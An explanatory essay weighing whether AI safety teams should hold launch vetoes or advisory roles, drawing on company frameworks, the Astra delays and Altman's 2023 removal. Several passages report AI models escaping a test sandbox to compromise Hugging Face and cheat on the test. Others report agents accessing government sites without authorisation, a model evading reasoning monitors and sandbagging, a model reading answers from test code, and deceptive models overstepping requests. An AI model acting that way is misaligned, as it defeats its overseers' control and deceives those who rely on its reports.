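# Should safety teams in AI companies oppose product leadership or work with it?

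## What safety teams do and what the dispute is about

Safety teams in AI companies find, measure or reduce the harm that a model or product could do. They work alongside product leaders, the executives and managers who decide what the company launches and when, and who answer for growth and revenue. The two groups meet whenever a new model is nearly ready, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about how much power the safety team should have. Some want it to have a veto, the formal power to stop a launch or a training run that others want to continue. Others prefer an advisory role, in which the team has a right to be heard before the decision but can't block it. The choice also affects whether staff trust each other, speak frankly and stay at the company.

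### The kinds of safety team

Companies divide safety work in different ways, but five kinds of it turn up repeatedly.

Dangerous-capability testers try to find out what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, according to its *Research* page. OpenAI's Preparedness team is responsible for predicting what new models will be able to do, setting targets for protections against those capabilities and keeping the protections on schedule, according to the OpenAI job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. Some tests are automatic question sets. Others are "uplift trials", in which one group attempts a dangerous task on paper with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it with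 only the internet.

Alignment researchers study what a model tends to do rather than what it could do. They test, for example, whether it is honest or would hide its actions from the people supervising it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, treats the two subjects separately because a model can be dangerous without being misaligned. Dangerous capabilities and misalignment can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, where they found information that helped them cheat on the test.

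Safeguards staff build the protections around a model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers (AI models that monitor conversations as they happen and can steer or stop a response) and investigators who look for patterns of abuse and shut down accounts. The same team writes Anthropic's usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude, and brings in outside experts on subjects like terrorism and child safety to test whether the model's answers fit those rules. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* job advertisement describes a Model Policy team that works on the model's own behavior in areas including catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety.

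Launch review combines all of this before a release. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* is a job advertisement for someone to track risk tables, protections, monitoring plans and decision points from a product's first sketch until after its launch.

The safety team's counterpart is someone like the product manager in OpenAI's *Product Manager, Core Models*, who turns users' needs into requirements for the model, feeds evidence from its use into launch decisions, and defines success by balancing quality, usefulness, speed, safety, reliability and cost. Other product managers have commercial targets, such as the goals in OpenAI's *Product Manager, Self-Serve Business Growth Lead* for winning customers, keeping them and earning money from them. OpenAI advertises the launch-review job at $162,000 to $240,000 a year and the core-models job at $347,000 to $490,000. The gap suggests that the person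 who keeps the list of open risks may well be junior to the person who wants the launch. It is poor evidence that OpenAI values safety less, because the two jobs are different professions and the company offers its safety researchers up to $445,000.

### An invented launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron and plans to release it in three weeks. A rival is about to release a comparable model, and large customers are waiting to see which arrives first.

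A safety team can first act well before public release, when the company decides whether its own staff may use the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's testing, says the company held a 24-hour alignment review in early 2026 before opening an early version to widespread internal use. Anthropic had never done this before, and it worried that the model might damage its own infrastructure. Heron's alignment researchers could ask for the same kind of review.

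Then the capability testers run a biology trial. Twelve volunteers plan a hazardous procedure with Heron's help, and eight plan it with the internet alone. The Heron group does somewhat better, but the graders disagree about whether its best plan would work. The company has a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards and decisions. Under that policy, a model that gives novices "significant help" needs much stronger protections. Nobody can say for sure whether Heron gives that much help.

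Real test results can be ambiguous. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a score of zero. An earlier trial, reported in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, compared seven chemists who had the model with three who did not. In that card, the company concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Outsiders can also interpret the same results differently. OpenAI described its o3 model as on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. The critique *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* reviewed the published scores, several of which were at or above the level of human experts, and found that they seemed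 to show the model could already do this.

Heron's safety staff have several options. The testers can ask for a bigger trial, which would use up most of the three weeks. The safeguards team can treat the model as dangerous without waiting for proof and add filters. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it turned on extra safeguards for GPT-5 while acknowledging in the *GPT-5* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed its biological threshold. But filters also block legitimate biologists. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose broad filters over precise ones so that it could launch sooner, and planned to refine them afterwards.

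Policy staff might propose a narrower release. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, although its policy did not require that limit. The launch reviewers can write up the biology result, including any doubts about it, and recommend a delay. Someone can also refuse to sign off on the release if the company's rules give them that power. Once Heron is out, the safeguards team can watch for misuse and tighten the filters, which helps with some harms but comes too late for others.

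Product leadership has reasons to oppose a delay. The biology result may be noise. The rival's model may be no safer than Heron, in which case a delay would send customers to the rival without protecting anybody. It is fair to ask what three more weeks of testing would settle, and the testers should have an answer. If the executives listen to that answer and still decide to launch on the original date with the existing filters, that is an override, meaning a decision by someone senior to go ahead against the safety team's finding or advice.

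### The two positions

People who favour a veto start from that last moment. They argue that the people deciding can see how a delay would hurt them, while the harm from going ahead is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. Decision-makers can therefore reject the safety team's advice even when they are all decent and have read the report, and they will do so most often when the commercial stakes are highest.

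*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study of teams inside technology companies that can give advice but can't enforce it. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. The interviewees found product teams largely agreeable but still struggled to get their recommendations carried out. One summed up the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another had found that sometimes no vice-president would back the team in delaying a product. Several wanted reviews to be compulsory and wanted the authority to require changes before release. The sample is limited because the researchers approached more than 150 people and many declined, and the interviews mostly give the ethics workers' side. The study also focused on fairness and similar harms, at a time when few companies had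 written rules about catastrophic ones. The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented, though one such recommendation was enough for an auditor to be counted.

Those who favour an advisory role worry that a safety team with the power to block a launch will be told less in the weeks before the decision. The team learns much of what it knows from the people who built the product. If those people expect a refusal, they have a reason to come late, describe the model narrowly, or argue that their launch doesn't need a review at all. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* warns of a similar problem with the company's checks before software releases, which employees tend to sidestep if they find them too burdensome, especially when a deadline is close and the checks look like another obstacle.

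On this view, a safety team gets more done by finding things out early and being useful. When Anthropic tested a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, testers found that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, Anthropic built new detection methods, including a way to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts. By the company's account, nobody had to block anything. Rohin Shah, who heads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

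The interviews also support this side. One of Ali and colleagues' participants thought most of the anger at ethics reviews would disappear if the reviews came early, while a project could still change direction. Another very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and approached them with the idea that "I'm here to help you make a better product."

The two camps disagree because they make different guesses about whether Heron's executives would act on a clear warning. If the executives would, the company mainly needs clear warnings, and anything that makes engineers guarded with the testers does harm. If they would launch anyway, better information would only mean that they knew about the problem when they launched. A veto would help in that case, as long as it withstands pressure from above and its holder learns of the problem in time to use it.

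### Authority, independence and stance

Much of the argument confuses three separate matters. In a December 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Shah whether Google's chief executive could overrule his team. Shah answered that the team's role was advisory, which addressed who gets the last word. He then objected to the idea that safety staff and the company are adversaries, a separate question of how the two sides regard each other.

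The question of authority is who can stop a launch. For Heron, it is whether the head of testing can refuse to sign off or can only recommend a delay.

A safety team's independence depends on its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its pay, budget, promotions and priorities. The team is independent to the extent that the people whose work it judges don't control these things. Heron's head of testing might have a formal veto but may be reluctant to use it if their bonus depends on the launch date. A team without a veto could still be independent if it reports to the board and can write whatever it likes.

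Stance is whether safety staff and product staff treat each other as opponents or as partners. It shows in small things, such as whether an engineer who notices something odd in Heron's answers mentions it to a tester that afternoon. The word "adversarial" causes some confusion because "adversarial testing" means attacking a model to see what goes wrong. A tester can try to make Heron misbehave and still be on good terms with the people who trained it.

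Authority and stance can combine in any of four ways.

| | Collaborative stance | Adversarial stance |
|---|---|---|
| **Veto** | Google's launch engineers sign off releases and also help the launching teams | Heron's engineers expect a refusal and hold back the biology result; the reviewer learns of it on the last day and refuses to sign (invented) |
| **Advisory role** | Shah's team at Google DeepMind, as he describes it, supplies information and recommendations | Some ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had no authority and met defensive product teams |

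Google's Launch Coordination Engineers belong in the top left cell, which people tend to assume is empty. They are gatekeepers who sign off releases they judge safe, meaning that the service will stay up under load. They also advise developers, settle disputes between departments and press the owners of slow approval processes to simplify them. According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, they spend most of their time consulting with development teams. They keep their checklist short by requiring a good reason for each question, ideally a past launch disaster. They also have some independence, since they belong to the reliability department and Google gives them incentives to put reliability above other concerns.

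That is an easy case, though, because nobody on a product team wants the service to crash on launch day, and when it does, everyone can see that the gatekeepers had a point. With Heron's biology result, by contrast, the harm would fall outside the company, and if the launch goes ahead and nothing happens, both sides can go on believing they were right.

### What counts as a healthy organisation

People on both sides say their arrangement makes for a healthier company. That phrase is vague, so here organisational health means four observable things: bad news reaches management, people disagree openly, the company keeps its commitments, and skilled staff stay.

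At Heron's developer, the executive who decides would receive the biology result with the graders' disagreement included. A junior tester could argue for delay in a meeting with the product manager without hurting their chances at the next promotion round. If the published policy promised a second trial after an unclear result, the company would run it regardless of competition. The people who know how to run such a trial would still be at the company for the next model.

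None of this requires safety staff and product leaders to agree. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, started his company's AI ethics work and then left because he expected to find a problem just before a launch and have to report it without any protection. Until he resigned, an outsider could have thought the company had no such conflict. Resignations are much easier to see than warnings that someone decided not to send, and the person leaving sometimes explains the decision in public, as in the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), which concerns ethics promises that its author believes the company did not keep.

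## Powers to stop a launch in AI companies

The launch gate at Heron's developer determines whether anyone there could refuse to sign off. A launch gate is a fixed point at which a launch must pass a stated test or get a named person's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for such gates, and none of those rules lets an ordinary safety employee veto a release. Executives and board members hold that power. Launches do sometimes stop without a safety veto, as when OpenAI delayed one model and held back another in the late summer of 2026.

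### The parts of a launch gate

A gate needs a threshold, a description of the capability that changes what the company must do. OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it.

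In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. People can argue about what counts as "many" or "well-defended", so the company also needs tests.

A test may be only loosely connected to the threshold it is used to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tasks that OpenAI used to judge whether its Astra model had Critical capability in biology. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI chose 0.60 as the score that would cause concern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, though it acknowledged that choosing a mark was difficult.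 Astra scored 0.40 and also missed the marks on the other three tasks. None of the four involves making a weapon, so they measure only skills that might help someone make one. Tests can also reveal information about their answers. OpenAI retired an older protein test partly because some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

Someone then has to interpret the results. On four tests for High capability in biology, Astra scored above the expert mark on two and below it on a third. It passed the fourth only if OpenAI counted its refusals to answer as successes. OpenAI kept the High safeguards. The cybersecurity results were mixed too. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.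 Astra's first browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had an attack that worked on the official release. OpenAI classified the model as Critical. A company keen to avoid that label could have put more weight on Irregular's result.

After that, someone recommends what to do, and then someone, possibly the same person, makes the decision. A more senior person or body may be able to override it.

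A company can also avoid a launch restriction by changing it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the option to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. The revision also dropped persuasion as a risk category. The first version would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their interests. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for this change "entirely unpersuasive". Neither change overrode a finding about a particular model, but executives have less need to override findings if they can rewrite the thresholds.

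The power to stop a launch also depends on who is told about a result, and when. A board that learns about Heron's biology result after the launch can't use its power to stop the launch.

### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders from different departments, can recommend approving a launch, running more tests or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The original framework of December 2023 already had this structure. Under that version, the Preparedness team did the testing and sent its reports and recommendations to the advisory group. Leadership appointed the group's members and could decide without waiting for its advice.

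OpenAI's board sits above leadership and can reverse its decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety work, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied that the company had dealt with its concerns. Altman had sat on an earlier version of the committee but had left by then. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to attack and defend AI models, chairs the committee. It is the closest thing OpenAI has to an independent veto, though its members are directors, not staff. In a separate document published in May on how its practices fit with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

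Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the launch decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy. Under the rules adopted in 2024, staff write a report on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and colleagues and outside experts can comment on it. If the two officers then decide to launch, they first tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Since both officers have to make the decision, the Responsible Scaling Officer could presumably block a launch by refusing to agree. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he has an interest in the company's success.

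Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pausing training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did, but still intended to delay if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The new version also introduced regular public risk reports. In August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, it had disclosed that it had temporarily paused some advanced training because of concerns about rogue AI agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a company can pause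 more than its policy requires.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", and staff run early-warning tests meant to give an alert before a model reaches one. When a model reaches an alert level, the company prepares a response plan and sends it to what the framework calls appropriate governance bodies. Earlier versions named some of these bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by the co-founder Shane Legg and a Responsibility and Safety Council whose chairs included the chief operating officer. Rohin Shah has described his safety team as advisory, which fits this structure.

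| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | High and Critical capability | Capability thresholds, with company-wide risk reports since 2026 | Critical capability levels |
| **Test** | Automated tests, expert trials, outside testers | Automated tests, expert trials, outside testers | Early-warning tests |
| **Who interprets and recommends** | Preparedness team, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the risk and capability reports | Safety teams, in an advisory role |
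| **Who decides** | Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils of senior staff and executives |
| **Who can override** | The board; its safety committee can delay a release | The board | The framework names no one |
| **Who is told** | The board's safety committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unresolved risk |
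| **Can an ordinary safety employee veto a release?** | No | No; the Responsible Scaling Officer may be able to, but an executive took the post in 2024 | No such power in the framework |

At all three companies, the safety team's findings go to someone who is also responsible for the business. OpenAI had to use its launch gate in earnest in August 2026.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber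 capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI acted on preliminary test results. If it had waited for certainty, it could have kept working under the old controls for several more weeks. It treated "we can't rule it out" as enough reason to act, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. Heron's testers would benefit from the same rule.

The pause was only partial. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which other models had broken out of a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing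 safety.

One of OpenAI's new rules does let staff halt work. Automated monitors now watch training runs and tests that involve tools, and they page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of an important security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade an executive first. The rule applies only to a particular run and a particular kind of alert, and it doesn't prevent leadership from restarting the work the next day. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it internally, along with a period of restricted use.

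On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests more often and adding monitors that could stop unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

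OpenAI was clearer about who decided on the release than about who decided on the delay. Its system card refers to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and to leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient, following the procedure in the framework. For the August pauses, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had reached a conclusion and taken steps. It published neither the group's recommendation nor any dissent, so outsiders can't tell whether the group asked for more than it got.

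Some members might have had reason to, because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It had more control over its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble, and it could underperform on tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI considered the trend serious but noted that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. A safety researcher who thought the monitoring problem alone justified a longer delay would have had to persuade leadership, because neither condition for a Critical cybersecurity model mentions monitoring. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

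### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

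News organisations described the decision differently. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay and attributed it to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI dropped this version and meant to fix the problem in a later one.

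None of these accounts names the person or body that made the decision. Jain gave the reasons for it, but that does not show that Jain had the power to make it. Under the framework, leadership would decide with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's safety committee could also have stepped in. If the researchers raised the problem and the executives agreed and acted on it, the advisory role worked as its supporters hope.

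OpenAI's "bar" is also less clearly defined than its Critical threshold. The framework's thresholds describe dangerous capabilities, such as building cyberattacks, while GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour. The two overlap, since OpenAI counts good alignment among the protections that a model with Critical cyber capability needs. OpenAI had also said in August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework, but it published no level of deception above which it wouldn't launch. Leaders can apply an unwritten standard more strictly than a written one, as they may have done here, but they can also relax it without anyone noticing.

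The circumstances made caution easier than it would be for Heron's developer. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong OpenAI model. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. Releasing a more deceptive model then would have carried political and commercial risks.

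In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. That objection also applies to an internal veto, because moving the decision from the chief executive to the head of safety systems would still leave it with someone OpenAI pays.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise profits for investors. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work.

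The decision lasted only days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Other investors also pushed for Altman's return, and many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

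A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the board removed Sam Altman because of a loss of trust and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. People often remember the removal as a safety board trying to stop a reckless launch, but the directors gave a different reason. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, also said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

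Safety reviews were part of the dispute about candour, though. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI's directors learned of this from an employee. A veto over those releases would have been of little use to directors who believed that the reviews had taken place.

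The episode shows that a legal power depends on people accepting its use. The board couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and the staff could leave for Microsoft. But the episode is an imperfect guide to launch vetoes. When a board fires a popular chief executive with a vague explanation, employees have to choose between their leader and the board. They could much more easily accept a three-week delay to Heron justified by a published biology result, and few would resign over it.

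### The case for a veto and the appointment problem

Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's 2023 framework had no veto points. Nobody below the board could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted, and after November 2023 it was reasonable to doubt whether the board would try. A safety team with only an advisory role has to persuade the executives to stop a launch, but if the team has a veto, the executives have to persuade it to let the launch go ahead. At Heron's developer, a veto holder could insist on a second biology trial. The executives can still get their way by dismissing the veto holder or changing the rules, but colleagues and directors are likely to notice.

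The main objection to letting a safety adviser block launches is that it might make the company less careful by changing whom executives appoint. Executives lose little by appointing a cautious adviser whose advice they can reject. If the adviser could block their launches, they would have a strong reason to choose someone more accommodating.

Suppose Heron's developer plans ten launches. A cautious candidate would object to four of them and a lenient one would object to one. If the post is advisory, the executives appoint the cautious candidate and accept half of the objections, so they stop two launches. If the post carries a veto, they appoint the lenient candidate, who stops one. The advisory role stops more launches whenever the executives would accept more than a quarter of the cautious adviser's objections. If they would accept none, only the veto would stop a launch.

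Counting the launches that are stopped ignores how much harm each would have caused. Executives may accept advice when a delay matters little to the business and reject it when a rival is about to launch, and the second kind of case may matter most. A lenient veto holder who blocks only the worst launch in ten could prevent more harm than an adviser who talks executives out of two less dangerous ones. The objection also assumes that executives choose the veto holder, can tell in advance how strict a candidate will be, and care more about avoiding refusals than about looking responsible. It is much weaker if someone outside management makes the appointment. Executives also have a reason to prefer lenient advisers, because a cautious adviser's written warning could embarrass the company or end up in court.

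Of the cases here, the events of November 2023 best support the appointment argument, although they involved a board and not a safety team. After the directors used their power, most of them lost their seats to people the returning management could accept. Anthropic's choice of a co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer also fits the argument, but another explanation is that a co-founder may be one of the few people with enough standing to refuse the chief executive. Kolter's appointment at OpenAI counts against the argument, because a company that wanted a compliant gatekeeper would be unlikely to choose an expert in breaking AI models' defences.

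Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against the claim that nothing stops without a veto. In August, the framework's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development partly did what a veto holder might have done, since OpenAI had committed itself to a consequence before it knew which model would trigger it. But in both cases the leaders eventually agreed to wait. Supporters of a veto worry about a launch that executives still want after the safety team has said no. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its internal recommendations for anyone to know whether that has happened since it adopted the framework. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the board's committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

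## Influencing a launch without a veto

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has no veto, and Rohin Shah, who leads it, doesn't think it should need one. AGI here means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. When Wiblin interviewed Shah on 4 December 2025, the question listeners had sent in most often was whether the team could block the training or release of a model.

### Shah's case for advising

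Shah rejected the idea that safety staff and the company are adversaries, and described how his advice reaches the people who decide on launches. He takes a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who used to be head of safety and now helps lead post-training (turning a raw model into a usable assistant) for Gemini, Google's main family of models. If Dragan agrees, she recommends against the launch to the level above her.

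An objection is probably taken more seriously when it comes from someone who helps build the product. But this route depends on Dragan agreeing, and someone else in the same job might not. Shah gave no example of a recommendation stopping a launch, so it is hard to tell how much influence one has when the company badly wants to go ahead.

Shah also thinks outsiders misjudge what limits safety work. Gemini is a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that one set has to meet about 100 requirements by his count, such as following instructions, running quickly, speaking many languages and behaving safely. Changing the model to improve one of them can unexpectedly damage others, so a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, even if its leaders care about safety. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to tell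 them exactly what to change and why it won't break anything else.

If he is right, a veto is a poor tool for much of this work, because blocking a launch doesn't give engineers a working fix. Heron's testers could block the launch and still have no filter that stops dangerous biology questions without also stopping students' questions. But if there is room for only a few safety changes, somebody has to choose which to leave out, and a team that only advises doesn't make that choice.

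In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin challenged Shah on two points related to the veto, though not on the veto itself. He asked whether such a fragile process would make it hard to respond quickly to a new danger. Shah said that to some extent it would, although the company can update filters outside the model much faster than the model itself. Wiblin also pointed out that people outside the company might not share Shah's trust that he and his colleagues would act sensibly when the time came. They ask for specific promises because they can't campaign on a promise to do whatever turns out to be right.

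Shah answered that promises don't bind companies anyway, citing Anthropic, which had already softened the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. He approved of that change, because a promise that made sense two years ago can become harmful as research advances. He would rather have outside auditors with enough access to understand the details, who could then publish redacted findings. Wiblin compared this to the way central banks supervise commercial banks, with expensive specialists in constant contact with the firms. Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted, but he was less sure that it was politically possible.

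Shah likes auditors partly because they don't share the biases of people inside the company, but those biases would also affect an executive weighing his advice. He objects to written rules because they can't respond to new evidence and because people who want to get around them will. That objection doesn't count against a veto, since a person with a veto can respond to new evidence. That leaves his claim that hard power would be unhealthy inside a company, which he didn't argue for at any length.

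Shah also thinks people rely too much on tests run just before a launch. Companies keep their launch schedules as short as they can, so if tests have to finish before the launch, the people who design them have a strong incentive to make them fast. He can push for more time, but not an unlimited amount. He would rather rely on tests of earlier models and set the warning level well below the point of real danger, so that a result from a month ago still applies to the new model.

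That works for capabilities if they grow fairly smoothly, as he expects. It works less well for a model's behaviour, which a small change in post-training can alter a lot. Google DeepMind therefore tests some behaviours before every launch, such as whether the model would incite violence or help someone write a suicide note. Shah said the company wouldn't launch if the results were bad enough. The safety team hardly needs a veto when everyone has accepted a test like that in advance. Heron's biology trial is a harder case because nobody agreed beforehand what an ambiguous result would mean.

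### How advice changes a decision

Advice is most likely to change a launch if it arrives early, goes to someone who can act on it, uses a measure that person already cares about, and comes with a change they can make. Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who mostly work on fairness, harmful content and similar problems. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 of them at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly sell to other businesses. The researchers left out lawyers, policy staff and people who only did research because they wanted to interview people who dealt with products.

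Advisers often start too late. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that the vast majority of product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end of development. The engineer had stopped spending much time on recommendations like collecting new data and focused on fixes a team could still make. A manager at another team tried to track launch schedules but found that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret. With three weeks left, Heron's testers can suggest a filter, but if they had tested an earlier version of the model three months ago, they could have suggested changing what it learned.

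The advice then has to reach someone with the power to act on it. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, that was usually the product manager, who brought together the money, people and time for a project. Ethics staff sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for a fairness test or a better dataset out of its own budget. Dave, one of the ethics staff, would find out whose opinion mattered most on a team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results.

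These contacts are easy to lose. An intern, James, had three bosses in three months because his company kept reorganising, and he couldn't find out what his team had already tried. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some advisers are waiting for questions from product managers who don't know they exist.

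The choice of measure matters too, because companies often steer by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge their staff by them. Someone told Dave early in his job that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as one of these metrics would change everything. James's team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw evidence strong enough to do that. When advisers gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, but often there was no agreed answer.

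Advisers can get around some of this by building the measure themselves. In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Earlier accounting research had explained such experts' influence mainly by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. Hall and colleagues also looked at connections, but they gave a central role to "toolmaking", in which risk managers adopt, deploy and rework tools. They see experts inside a company as competing in a market for managers' attention. A risk manager whose tool has become part of a manager's routine presumably doesn't have to win that attention again for every decision.

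The same thing can happen in technology companies. Some of the teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied added fairness measures to their companies' A/B testing systems, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Engineers then saw the fairness figures next to the business figures without having to ask for them. Heron's testers could similarly have the training team run a short biology test on every version, alongside its tests of coding and speed. The product manager would see the score rise over several months and could plan for it.

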